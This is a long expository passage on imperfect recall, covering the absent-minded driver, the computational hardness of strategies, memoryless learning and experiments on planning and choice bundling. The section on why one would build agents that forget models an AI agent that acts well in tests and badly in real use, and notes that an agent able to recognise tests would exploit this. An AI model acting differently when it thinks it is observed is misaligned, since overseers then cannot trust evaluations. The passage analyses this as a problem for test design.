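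Suppose the driver always knows which strategy he is following and can change it on the road. He leaves the bar following "continue" and plans to switch to "exit" after continuing once. He continues through the first intersection and makes the switch. At the second, he finds that he is following "exit", so he turns off and gets 4. His current strategy works as a record of whether he has passed the first intersection. He therefore can't be free to change his strategy, always know what it is, and still be unable to tell the intersections apart. This is an extreme case of Halpern's objection to the standard model.

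Imperfect knowledge of his strategy would help him too. If he remembers the switch with probability m and otherwise thinks he is still following "continue", the plan is worth 4m + (1 − m), or 1 + 3m. This is better than using the die if m is greater than 1/9.

The same problem affects the woman who forgets where she parked. If she still knows in the morning that she drew "park left, walk left", she can work out where the car is, so her information set understates what she knows.

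Piccione and Rubinstein report that Halpern's 1997 reply to them used ideas from computer science to propose a new model in which one can state explicitly what an agent knows about the strategy it is using. They describe it as the only reply that tried to enrich the standard model in this way. In their paper, they had already identified partial recall of one's strategy as a problem that needs new analytical tools.

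### Two mistakes about the list

One mistake is to count on a one-off exception that no rule would produce. A driver who has no die and plans to continue thinks that exiting just this once would be worth 2. With the red and green lamps, he could average 2, because the rule "exit only at the red lamp" makes him exit at one intersection and not the other. Without the lamps, nothing physically prevents him from doing the same, but he has no instruction that would make him do it. Whatever persuades him to exit here would also have persuaded him at the first intersection, so he would end up in the bad area.

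Aumann, Hart and Perry avoid this mistake because they use one-off exceptions only to test a plan and don't treat the value of an exception as the value of a plan.

The opposite mistake is to treat two situations as the same when the agent could use a difference between them. Ayres (1998) warns against this in *Extensive Games of Imperfect Recall and Mind Perfection*, when deciding which decision points a player might confuse. He calls two points similar if the same player moves at both and has the same actions. But if the player can tell light from dark, "left when light" and "left when dark" are different actions, so the points aren't similar. A driver who passes the first exit at dusk and the second after dark can plan a different action for each, even if the exits look the same in daylight.

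The driver can use a difference between the bends only if he can notice it on the spot and has a rule for responding to it. If he can't remember the first bend, he can't use the fact that the second is sharper. But he can use a difference without being able to work out from it where he is, as with the lamps. A driver who ignores the lamps and rolls a die gives up 0.67 per trip, and one who ignores the 80% signs gives up 1.39.

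Ignoring a difference can also be the right choice. If home were worth only 1.2 and the other payoffs stayed the same, following the signs would earn him about 0.93, less than he would get by continuing every time.

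## Computing and learning good strategies without full memory

Once the driver has a list of the rules he can follow, he can find the best one with a few lines of algebra. In larger problems, even a computer may not find the best rule in a reasonable time. In 2026, Tewolde and colleagues published the first benchmark for agents with imperfect recall, a set of 61 problems with trees of up to 23 million points. They ran Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program that returns the best strategy if it finishes, on these problems. It finished on 17, all with trees of fewer than 100,000 points. Other programs worked on much larger trees, but they look only for a strategy that passes the causal thirder's test, meaning that the agent can't gain by changing a single action.

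### The expected payoff as a polynomial

The driver's expected payoff, 4p(1 − p) + p², is a polynomial in p. In a larger problem, the expected payoff is a polynomial in the probabilities of all the agent's actions.

In their 2023 paper, Tewolde and colleagues use a small example with two information sets. At one of them, which she may reach twice, the agent chooses L, C or R. At the other she chooses X or Y. She gets 5 for L, then R, then X. She gets 1 for R followed immediately by Y, and nothing for any other path. If each letter stands for the probability of that action, her expected payoff is

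5·L·R·X + R·Y.

If she always chooses Y, her best plan is always to choose R, which earns 1. If she always chooses X, she should toss a fair coin between L and R, which earns 5 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/4 on average, the most she can get. But she may never find this plan if she adjusts her strategy at one information set at a time. If she starts out always choosing Y and R, she gains nothing by only switching to X or only mixing L and R.

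With perfect recall, she could settle the last decisions first and work backwards to the earlier ones. A computer can do this quickly even for a large tree.

Any polynomial can arise as an agent's expected payoff, a result that Tewolde and colleagues credit to their 2023 paper and to a 2020 paper by Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan. They illustrate it with 2x²y − 3xyz, where each variable lies between 0 and 1. To turn this into a decision problem, chance can pick one of the two terms with equal probability. If it picks 2x²y, the agent makes two decisions at information set X and one at Y. If it picks −3xyz, she makes one decision at each of X, Y and Z. She goes left with probability x at X, y at Y and z at Z. Going left every time earns 4 for the first term and −6 for the second, and going right at any point earns nothing. The payoffs are twice the coefficients because each term comes up half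 the time. Her best plan is to go left at X and Y and right at Z, which earns 2 on average.

This example is easy, but a general method for finding the best strategy would have to maximise every polynomial of this kind, including the hard ones.

### How hard is it to find the best strategy?

Suppose an agent at a party has to name two guests who know each other. She names one, forgets that she has done so, and then names another. She has a complete list of who knows whom. Her best plan is to find the largest group of guests who all know one another and draw a name from it at random each time. This follows from a theorem that Motzkin and Straus proved in 1965. She fails only if she draws the same name twice, so if the group has k members, she succeeds with probability 1 − 1/k. Any fast method for calculating her best chance of success would therefore also give the size of the largest group,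 and nobody knows a fast way to calculate that for every guest list.

Finding the largest group is a standard NP-hard problem. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check a proof of "yes". A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every question in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem can be solved quickly.

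Tewolde and colleagues proved in 2023 that finding the best strategy is NP-hard even when the tree has a single information set and no path longer than three steps. In *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues proved that it is also NP-hard when the tree has no chance moves and the agent acts at most twice, as at the party. The problem remains NP-hard without absentmindedness, although the agent then has a best strategy that involves no randomising.

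Even a rough answer is hard to compute. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, it is NP-hard to tell whether some strategy reaches a given target or every strategy misses it by at least a tenth. An exact answer may also require irrational probabilities, which a computer can't write out in full. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan placed the exact question in a class called ∃ℝ, which is at least as hard as NP.

The table gives the main results. A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

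| Task | Result | What the class covers |
|---|---|---|
| Tell whether a lone agent can reach a target payoff, within a margin | NP-complete | Questions where a computer can quickly check a proof of "yes" |
| Answer the same question exactly | ∃ℝ-complete | Whether polynomial equations and inequalities have a solution in real numbers |
| Find a strategy that is stable for an evidential halfer, with a limited number of actions at each set | PLS-complete | Improving a solution by separate steps until no step helps |
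| Find a strategy that is stable for a causal thirder | CLS-complete | Improving a solution by smooth movement until no small movement helps |
| Find strategies for several players that are stable in the causal sense | PPAD-complete | Finding a point that a given function leaves unchanged |
| Tell whether several players have a Nash equilibrium, within a margin | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Whether some choice holds up against every possible reply |

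CLS consists of the problems in both PLS and PPAD. Nobody knows a fast method for all of them, but they are probably easier than NP-hard problems. The CLS and PLS results are about finding very precise answers. If moderate precision is enough, Tewolde and colleagues show that a computer can quickly find a stable strategy for a causal thirder, and for an evidential halfer who has few actions at each set. Finding the best strategy isn't easy even at moderate precision.

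The 2023 proof for the causal thirder covered only problems with a known lower limit on how often the agent visits each information set it may reach. A causal thirder divides by the expected number of visits, so when visits are very rare, a tiny calculation error becomes a large one. The 2024 paper removes the need for this limit by measuring every gain from the start of the problem, which avoids the division.

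### When several players forget

A game with several forgetful players may have no equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues describe a penalty shoot-out in which the shooter picks a side before the whistle and again just before she kicks, when she has forgotten her first choice. She scores only if her two choices match and the goalkeeper dives to the other side.

If the kicker favours one side, the goalkeeper dives that way, and she would do better to switch. If she tosses a fair coin for each of her two choices, they match only half the time. When the goalkeeper is equally likely to dive either way, she would do better to pick left both times, but then he would always dive left, so no pair of behavioural strategies is stable. A mixed strategy would solve the problem, but she would have to remember what she had drawn.

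In such games, even deciding whether an equilibrium exists is harder than the problems in NP, under standard assumptions. Strategies that are stable in the causal sense always exist, and finding one is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary game. Tewolde and colleagues ask whether causal reasoning therefore suits agents with limited computing power. It may suit them for finding strategies, but the strategies it finds can be very poor.

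### Searching by small steps

The 2023 paper proves that a strategy is stable for a causal thirder exactly when it meets the first-order conditions for a maximum, known as the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions. An action's slope is the rate at which the expected payoff rises as that action becomes more likely. The conditions require that, at each information set, all the actions the agent uses have the same slope and no unused action has a higher one. If the driver continues with probability c and exits with probability e, his expected payoff is c² + 4ce. The slope for continuing is 2c + 4e, and the slope for exiting is 4c. Both equal 8/3 when c = 2/3, so that strategy meets the conditions.

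A computer can therefore search by gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting the probabilities in the direction that raises the payoff, but someone has to choose a suitable step size. If each step changes the driver's p by a tenth of the slope 4 − 6p, p goes from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.64 and 0.656, approaching 2/3. If each step changes p by half the slope, p goes from 0.5 to 1, then to 0, then back to 1, and never settles.

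Regret matching needs no step size. It keeps a running total for each action. Each round, it adds the action's slope minus the average slope under the current strategy, then sets the probabilities in proportion to the totals. One common version resets negative totals to zero before setting the probabilities. For the driver, starting from 0.5, this version produces 1, 0.2, 0.656, and then 0.664.

In the benchmark tests, this version of regret matching matched or beat every other method's payoff on 71% of the problems, compared with 44% for plain gradient ascent. Tewolde and colleagues conclude that regret matching consistently outperforms the usual methods and is often much faster. The comparison is closer with AMSGrad, a gradient method that adapts its steps, which reached a stable strategy within the limits on 98% of the problems, compared with 90% for regret matching. But the researchers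 tried 27 settings of AMSGrad for each problem and counted only the fastest, while regret matching had nothing to tune. On one problem with 2.2 million points, AMSGrad took 23 minutes to reach a stable strategy with a payoff of 15.87, while regret matching took over three hours to reach one with a payoff of 16.36.

Both methods can stop at a poor strategy. Suppose the agent at the party draws names equally often from three guests who all know one another, and every other guest is a stranger to at least two of the three. She succeeds 2/3 of the time, and no small change to her probabilities helps. She would succeed 4/5 of the time by drawing equally often from another group of five who all know one another, but she would have to change all her probabilities together to switch to that strategy.

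Regret matching can also overshoot. Consider again the agent who must play left for the first half of the rounds and right for the rest, with her memory wiped after each round. Her best strategy is to toss a fair coin every round, which succeeds with probability 1/16 when there are four rounds. If regret matching starts from any other probability, its first adjustment produces "always left" or "always right", which never succeeds. It then stays there, because both slopes are zero. A gradient method that starts close enough to the fair coin converges to it.

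Tewolde and colleagues also construct problems where both kinds of method usually fail. When the payoff is 10(x¹⁰ − 0.1)², about 79% of starting points lead to x = 0, where the payoff is 0.1, compared with 8.1 at x = 1.

These failures were less common in the benchmark tests than the theory allows. On every simulation and detection problem that Gurobi solved, the faster methods found a strategy with the same value. They did worse on randomly generated problems. On one with about 24,000 points, Gurobi had found a strategy with a value of 0.72 when its time ran out, and none of the other methods exceeded 0.68.

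### Learning without a memory

All these methods start from a complete tree, but a learning agent usually has no tree and has to improve by trial and error. Reinforcement learning is the study of such agents, and most of its early theory assumed that the agent could see everything relevant about its current state. In 1994, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan dropped this assumption in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* and studied memoryless policies, which choose an action from the current observation alone. For an agent with such a policy, all the moments when it gets the same observation form one information set, which it may visit many times.

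Their main example can be pictured as a robot in one of two rooms that look identical to it. The robot can go east or west, and it earns 1 whenever it moves to the other room and loses 1 whenever it bumps into a wall. Suppose each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's.

| How the robot chooses | Total value |
|---|---|
| Always east, starting in the west room | −8 |
| Toss a fair coin at each step | 0 |
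| Alternate east and west, with a bump on the first step | 8 |
| See which room it is in and go to the other | 10 |

"Always east" earns 1 on the first step and loses 1 on every later step, for a total of 1 − 9 = −8. Flipping a coin does better because it doesn't keep the robot stuck at the same wall. Alternating does better still, but the robot has to remember its last action or keep track of time.

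Multiplying the rewards by a thousand also multiplies the gaps between the rows by a thousand. Singh and colleagues conclude that there is no limit to how much reward an agent can lose by confusing just two states, or to how much better the best random memoryless policy can be than the best deterministic one.

They also examine Q-learning, which keeps an estimate, for each observation and action, of the total reward that will follow. When the agent can see its state, the final estimates don't depend on how it behaved while learning, as long as it tried every action in every state often enough. But when states look alike, its behaviour does affect the estimates, because it changes how often the agent is in each room when it makes a given observation. The driver has the same difficulty, since his chance of being at the first intersection depends on his own p.

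Value estimates can be wrong even when the agent's behaviour is fixed. Suppose two corridors end at doors that look the same, but only one door has a reward behind it. A learner that updates its estimate for each corridor from its estimate for what it sees next will value both corridors equally, because it has a single estimate for both doors.

There may also be no policy that is best for every observation. Singh and colleagues give an example in which making one action more likely raises the value of one observation and lowers the value of another. The learner therefore needs a single measure of how well a policy does overall.

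### Choosing the rule instead of the action

A programmer who has to install a rule before the agent starts already has such a measure. She can compare the rules by their average payoff across the situations where the agent will use them, and install the best one. This is the designer's approach, which plans over decision rules instead of actions. For the driver, she could simulate 900 trips for each value of p and keep the value with the highest total payoff. Because she would be counting trips, she wouldn't have to choose between thirding and halving.

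Tewolde and colleagues favour a related standard for artificial agents and teams, which is to judge each change in strategy by its effect on the expected payoff from the start of the game, even when the agent can only change what it does at one information set. They accept that a person might care more about her prospects from now on.

The two standards can differ in practice when the agent settles for an approximate solution. Suppose the agent reaches some situation once in 1,000 runs, and choosing badly there reduces its reward by 1. Measured from the start, the mistake reduces expected reward by only 0.001. A program that stops once no change would gain more than 0.01 may leave the mistake in place, even though an agent in that situation would lose 1.

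The designer's approach and ordinary learning can also lead to different rules when the environment responds to the agent's policy. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell and colleagues studied such cases for value-based learners, which estimate the reward from each action and favour the actions with the highest estimates. They proved that such a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning one whose actions are all best given that the agent has that policy. In some environments, this excludes the best policy.

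Newcomb's problem shows how this happens. Suppose a learner faces it many times and takes only box B with probability q. The predictor knows q and puts the million in B with that same probability, independently of what the learner does this time. Taking only B earns an average of $1,000,000q, and taking both boxes earns $1,000 more. If q is 0.9, the averages are $900,000 and $901,000, so the learner shifts towards taking both boxes. This lowers q and both averages, but the $1,000 difference remains, so the learner keeps shifting until it takes both boxes every time and earns $1,000 a round. A designer who compared whole policies would set q to 1, and the learner would earn $1,000,000 a round.

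The learner's records are accurate, but they don't show it how the averages would change if it had a different q.

For the driver, this restriction doesn't exclude the best policy. A learner that averages its results over visits to intersections estimates the value of continuing as (4 − 2p)/(1 + p) and the value of exiting as 4p/(1 + p). These are a causal thirder's values, and they are equal at p = 2/3. But a learner that always chooses the action with the higher estimate doesn't randomize, so it keeps switching between the two actions, like the driver who has no die. Bell and colleagues found a similar problem more generally. A ratifiable policy always exists in the environments they studied, but a learner may be unable to settle on it.

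The designer's approach has its own drawbacks. The designer has to know how the environment will respond to each rule, or try each one long enough to find out. There can also be far too many rules to compare, as the complexity results show.

### Why build an agent that forgets?

Computers have reliable memory, but copies of a program don't automatically share what they know, which is one reason to study artificial agents without full memory. Tewolde and colleagues imagine a company that installs a recommendation program on many phones and receives data from them only once a day. If every copy follows the same deterministic rule, all the users see the same content and the company learns little. The company would do better if each copy randomised.

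People may also want an agent to delete what it has learned. For example, a driving assistant that takes over when the driver makes a serious mistake has to judge her skill to do this well, but it isn't allowed to store information about her. Similarly, a medical program that looks for blood donors has to forget the records of anyone unsuitable. Tewolde and colleagues turn this into a benchmark that resembles Battleship, except that the player forgets every shot that missed and may fire at the same empty square again.

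Forgetting can also save computing power. Poker programs often treat situations as identical if they differ only in unimportant details of the past, which leaves more capacity for representing the present. The first programs to beat top professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em used this technique.

Another reason is that developers test agents in simulation. A test is informative only if the agent can't tell it from real use. In 2015 it emerged that Volkswagen had equipped some diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests, so the cars could behave differently during them. If an agent can't recognise a test and doesn't remember earlier ones, its decisions in tests and in real use belong to the same information set.

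Suppose an agent gets a payoff of 10 for acting badly in real use and 1 for acting well. The developer first tests it n times. If it acts badly in any test, the developer discards it and its payoff is 0. If the agent acts well with probability g each time, its expected payoff is gⁿ(10 − 9g). This is highest at g = 10n/(9(n + 1)) when n is less than 9, and at g = 1 when n is 9 or more.

| Number of tests | Agent's best chance of acting well each time | Chance that it passes and then acts badly |
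|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 56% | 25% |
| 2 | 74% | 14% |
| 4 | 89% | 7% |
| 9 | 100% | 0% |

The tests help by removing some agents that act badly and giving the rest a reason to act well. Nine tests are enough here only because acting badly is worth ten times as much as acting well. If the agent could recognise the tests, it would act well in them and badly afterwards, and earn 10 no matter how many tests there were.

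Tewolde and colleagues give a version in which the developer tests the agent at most twice, each time running another test with probability 4/5. The agent does best by acting well about 55% of the time, which earns it 2.43. Always acting badly is also stable and earns 2, because the developer sometimes runs no test. A search by small steps would end at this second strategy if it started with the agent acting well less than about 2% of the time.

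A developer might also want to know how much an agent would gain from a better memory. Berker and colleagues prove that calculating the gain is NP-hard even for a single agent. When only some of the missing memory can be restored, choosing which part to restore is also NP-hard.

With several players, a better memory can leave everyone worse off. Berker and colleagues describe Alice, who is deciding whether to trust an investment program that starts with a free trial. The program can't remember whether the trial is over. Alice catches it if it tries to cheat during the trial, but if it cheats afterwards, it gets away with her money.

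Suppose the program gets 0 for cheating during the trial, 2 for cheating afterwards and 1 for never cheating. It then faces the driver's problem with home worth 2, so its best plan is never to cheat. Alice can work this out, so she trusts the program and both of them gain. If someone upgrades the program so that it remembers the trial, it will behave well until the trial ends and then cheat. Alice can predict this too, so she walks away and neither of them gains.

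## How people choose: experiments on forgotten and repeated choices

To test whether people would abandon the driver's plan on the road, an experimenter has to make them unable to tell one decision from another. Huck and Müller (2000), in *Absent-minded drivers in the lab*, argued that the standard methods of experimental economics can't make people absentminded, so they used two participants in place of the single driver.

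### Two people on one road

Huck and Müller tested Gilboa's model, in which separate agents act at the two intersections. Deck and Sarangi (2006) describe the design in *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab*. One player decided at the first exit and another at the second, and both earned the same payoff from each trip. The experimenters assigned the roles at random, and each player chose without knowing their own role or whether the other had already chosen.

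When players got a new random partner each round, their choices came close to the equilibrium in which both use the same p. That p is also the best plan to make at the bar. When the same two people kept playing together, they learned to coordinate, with one exiting and the other continuing.

In this experiment, strangers who couldn't coordinate ended up near the best plan, but nobody forgot anything. The result applies to the driver only if he treats himself at the other intersection as he would treat a stranger. Deck and Sarangi add that people care about their partner's payoff and may like to give the partner a turn, so they may exit less often than they would alone.

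### Making people lose track

Deck and Sarangi tried to make individual players forget by dividing their attention. They gave 54 students at the University of Arkansas handheld computers, often in noisy places such as the student union. Every five seconds, a student had to choose "exit" or "stay" on a road map showing three payoffs, and also match a letter for 10 cents. Each of 15 maps appeared twice over 30 periods, but never in consecutive periods. The first choice on a map applied to its first exit and the second choice to its second exit.

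Afterwards, the students took a test on which maps they had seen. They averaged 7.53 correct answers out of 14, where guessing would average 7. They recognised 63% of the maps they had seen, but also claimed to recognise 55% of the new ones. Their scores differed significantly from guessing on one statistical test but not on another, so they may have remembered a little.

On the map closest to the driver's problem, the first exit paid $1, the second $5 and the end of the road $2. These are the driver's payoffs plus one, so the best p is still 2/3. Only 35% of the students continued the first time they saw this map. Their choices would have earned about $1.76 on average, less than the $2 they would have got by always continuing.

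In the last stage, the students chose one action for both exits of a map, without time pressure. On the $1, $5, $2 map, 54% chose to continue although they had earlier taken the first exit. Deck and Sarangi conclude that many people exhibit the paradox.

Their other maps make this less convincing.

| Payoffs (first exit, second exit, end) | Best p | Students who continued on the first showing |
|---|---|---|
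| $1, $5, $2 | 67% | 35% |
| $2, $5, $3 | 75% | 24% |
| $3, $5, $1 | 25% | 31% |
| $2, $4, $1 | 33% | 35% |
| $1, $4, $3 | 100% | 63% |
| $2, $5, $4 | 100% | 36% |

On five of the six maps, between 24% and 36% of the students continued, although the best p ranged from 25% to 100%. The $2, $5, $4 map presents no paradox, because a student who thinks either exit equally likely expects $3.50 from exiting and $4 from continuing. Most students still took the first exit. Deck and Sarangi find this perplexing, especially since most students continued on the $1, $4, $3 map, where each payoff is only a dollar lower. Something other than the driver's reasoning must have led students to exit, perhaps the $5 payoff.

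Levati, Uhl and Zultan (2013), in *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*, point out another problem. In the last stage, the students made a single choice that applied to both exits, so they couldn't randomise separately at each one. In the stage with time pressure they could, by choosing afresh each time a map appeared. A student might therefore behave differently in the two stages because the options differed, without having changed their mind.

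### Planning with an urn

Levati and colleagues had people randomise the same way in both stages. They had 144 students in Jena fill an imaginary urn with 100 balls, each marked "exit" or "continue", and a computer drew a ball at each exit. The number of "continue" balls is therefore p as a percentage. The students first planned an urn for each of 56 maps. Then they saw every map twice, mixed with extra maps, and chose an urn at each showing, for 144 decisions in all. They had no time limit.

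For half of the students, the first showing of a map always applied to the first exit. For the other half, the computer decided at random which showing applied to which exit, so even with a perfect memory they could not have known where they were. Half of each group also guessed which exit they were at and bet on the guess.

One of the maps had the driver's payoffs multiplied by ten, so the best p was 67%.

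| How showings matched exits | Guessed which exit? | Average p when planning | Average p on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| In order | No | 77% | 53% |
| In order | Yes | 78% | 44% |
| At random | No | 80% | 76% |
| At random | Yes | 74% | 69% |

Levati and colleagues compared planning with acting on ten maps where the second exit paid most. In all four versions, students continued less often on the road than they had planned on every map, and 37 of the 40 differences are statistically significant at the 10% level. Their probability of continuing on the road was on average 69% of the planned figure when showings came in order, and 85% when the computer matched showings to exits at random.

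When the showings came in order, a map that appeared late in the session was more likely to be on its second showing. The students sensibly used this clue and continued less as the session went on. The random version removes the clue, so it is the better test.

With the driver's own payoffs, the small drop in the random version isn't evidence for Piccione and Rubinstein's analysis over that of Aumann, Hart and Perry. The students had planned to continue with a probability above the best plan's 2/3, and on Aumann, Hart and Perry's view too, a driver whose p is above 2/3 gains by exiting at the current intersection. The drop brought the students closer to 2/3.

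A map with payoffs of 20, 50 and 30 separates the two views better. The best plan is to continue 75% of the time, but the students in the random versions planned to continue only 61% and 64% of the time. By Aumann, Hart and Perry's test, they should then have continued more often than planned once on the road, but they continued less often, 56% and 58% of the time. This fits Piccione and Rubinstein's account, though the drop is small. Everyone planned before they acted, so practice or tiredness could explain part of it.

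The students' guesses about which exit they were at suggest another explanation. In the random version, these guesses could be no more accurate than a coin toss. Yet with the driver's payoffs, students chose an average p of 75% when they guessed "first exit" and 59% when they guessed "second exit". Levati and colleagues suggest that people sometimes act as if they knew where they were. Someone who does this isn't weighing the two intersections by thirding or halving.

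These results can show whether people tend to change their plans and whether committing in advance would earn them more money. They can't show that a driver *ought* to change his plan, because people also plan badly. On a map with payoffs of 30, 50 and 10, the best p was 25%. The students' average p was between 37% and 45% when they planned and between 28% and 31% on the road, so changing their plans improved them. Whether a driver who has already found the best plan should keep it depends on the arguments about belief and control, which these experiments don't test.

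### Treating today's choice as a precedent

Someone trying to give up smoking knows which evening it is, and could in principle smoke tonight and abstain tomorrow. But tomorrow she will have the same reasons to smoke. The psychiatrist George Ainslie proposes that people resist temptation by treating today's choice as a precedent for a series of choices.

His theory starts from how people value rewards that they have to wait for. In many experiments, the value of a reward falls steeply over a short delay and more slowly after that. Psychologists describe this with a hyperbolic formula:

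value = amount/(1 + k × delay),

where k measures how impatient the person is. *Cognitive requirements of competing neuro-behavioral decision systems* explains how this produces temptation. A smaller reward can briefly look better than a larger, later one when it is about to arrive, even if the person preferred the larger one from further away.

Suppose k is 0.3 per day, and someone can have 60 now or 100 in three days. The 100 is worth 100/1.9, or 52.6, so she takes the 60. Ten days earlier, the 60 was worth 15 to her and the 100 was worth 20.4, so she would have chosen to wait. Her preference switches a little over a day before the smaller reward is due.

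Now suppose she will face the same choice three times, ten days apart, and she adds up what each series is worth to her today.

| Choice | Value today of the smaller reward | Value today of the larger reward |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 60.0 | 52.6 |
| In 10 days | 15.0 | 20.4 |
| In 20 days | 8.6 | 12.7 |
| All three | 83.6 | 85.7 |

If she has to choose one series or the other, she now prefers to wait. Two choices would not have been enough, because the first two rows add up to 75 for the smaller rewards and 73 for the larger ones.

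Adding up the choices changes her mind only because she discounts hyperbolically. Under exponential discounting, value falls by the same percentage every day, so each later pair of rewards would be a scaled-down copy of today's pair. If she preferred the smaller reward today, she would also prefer the series of smaller rewards.

### Experiments with bundled choices

Psychologists call this effect choice bundling. Kirby and Guastello (2001) compared three ways of offering people a series of choices. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a systematic review, describes the conditions:

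- In the free condition, participants made a separate choice on each occasion, for example one today and one in two weeks.
- In the suggested condition, they had the same free choices, but heard at the first one that it would usually predict what they chose later.
- In the forced condition, their first choice fixed all the others.

People became more willing to wait in the suggested condition, and more willing still in the forced condition. Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues found the same pattern with this design. Of the four bundling experiments in the review, three found that bundling increased people's willingness to wait.

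The suggested condition comes closest to Ainslie's theory, because participants could still change their minds later. But the experimenters themselves suggested the link between the choices, and a participant might have taken the remark as a hint about what the experimenters wanted to see. In the forced condition nobody has to predict their own behaviour, so it tests only whether people add up the rewards as the formula implies.

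Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, noticed that bundling in all the earlier procedures had also increased the total amount of money on offer. People discount large sums less steeply than small ones, so the larger totals could have produced some or all of the effect. They kept the totals fixed and asked 252 people online to choose between $500 starting now and $1,000 starting after a delay, paid in one, three or nine equal instalments. The interval between instalments was the same as the first delay. All the choices were hypothetical.

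Participants were willing to accept longer delays when the money came in more instalments, and the effect was largest with nine. The formula predicts that someone who would wait up to 100 days for a single payment of $1,000 would accept a delay of about 153 days with three instalments and about 245 with nine. On average, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the formula's predictions. But the data did not pass Stein and Madden's stricter test of whether the remaining difference was negligible, so the formula may be slightly off.

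As in the forced condition, one choice settled all the payments in this experiment. Paying the $500 in instalments also makes the tempting option less attractive, because most of the money no longer arrives immediately. The formula includes this effect, which is unrelated to setting a precedent.

*Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* (Stein, Brown and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to 302 people who smoked at least ten cigarettes a day. About half chose between gains and the rest between losses. The amounts were again hypothetical, with fixed totals. Bundling led people to give more weight to both delayed gains and delayed losses, with a larger effect on losses. A smoker might therefore respond more to the series of harms from continuing to smoke than to the series of benefits from stopping, but the experiment measured choices about money and did not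 test whether anyone smoked less.

Rats also became more willing to wait as the number of rewards in a bundle grew, though a rat probably does not think of its choice as a precedent. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* treats the bundling in Ainslie's theory as metacognition, because the person must combine future rewards mentally. In the rat experiments, and in those of Stein and his colleagues, the experimenter combined the rewards. There is good evidence that people value a bundle roughly as Ainslie expects, but much less evidence that they resist temptation in daily life by making bundles for themselves.

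### Does giving in today change anything later?

The philosopher Michael Bratman objects that today's choice need not cause later choices. If smoking tonight won't cause a smoker to smoke tomorrow, it isn't clear why she should consider tomorrow's cigarettes when she decides whether to smoke tonight. She needs a reason to treat tonight's choice as a precedent, beyond the fact that she would do better if she did.

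In the example with three rewards, she could also take the 60 today and wait on the other two occasions. That is worth 60 + 20.4 + 12.7 = 93.1 to her today, more than either uniform series in the table. Thinking about a series can therefore weaken her self-control, because it lets her give in now while expecting to wait next time.

Ainslie replies that today's choice does have an effect, because it changes what she expects of herself. In ten days she will again have 60 in front of her, and if she looks only at that choice, she will take it. She has a reason to wait only if she believes that waiting will keep the series going, and she will find this harder to believe if she remembers giving in last time. Her lapse today would then help cause the next one.

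Ainslie's reply answers Bratman when today's choice has a large enough effect on her later ones. Suppose she will wait on both later occasions if she waits today, and that giving in today creates some chance that she gives in on both. By her present values, waiting today is worthwhile only if that chance is above about 78%. In a longer series, a lower chance would be enough, because more rewards would be at stake. But if she can tell herself that today is a special case, such as her birthday, she may be able to give in without expecting to do so again. Ainslie's reply then gives her no reason to wait. A resolute chooser would still wait, because she acts on her plan, not on a forecast of her own behaviour.

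The absent-minded driver can't use Ainslie's solution either, because he won't remember at the second intersection what he did at the first. The smoker's choice may be both evidence of her later choices and a cause of them, so causal and evidential decision theorists can both advise her to resist if the effect is strong enough.

An experiment could measure how a single lapse affects later choices by inducing some people to give in once and then comparing them with people who held out. If the lapse made no difference, Ainslie's reply would fail for those people, even if they went on treating each choice as a precedent. If it did make a difference, they would have a reason to consider it. How much weight it deserved would still depend on whether they ought to judge the series by the values they hold when tempted or by those they held ten days earlier, when they would have preferred to wait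 even for a single reward.
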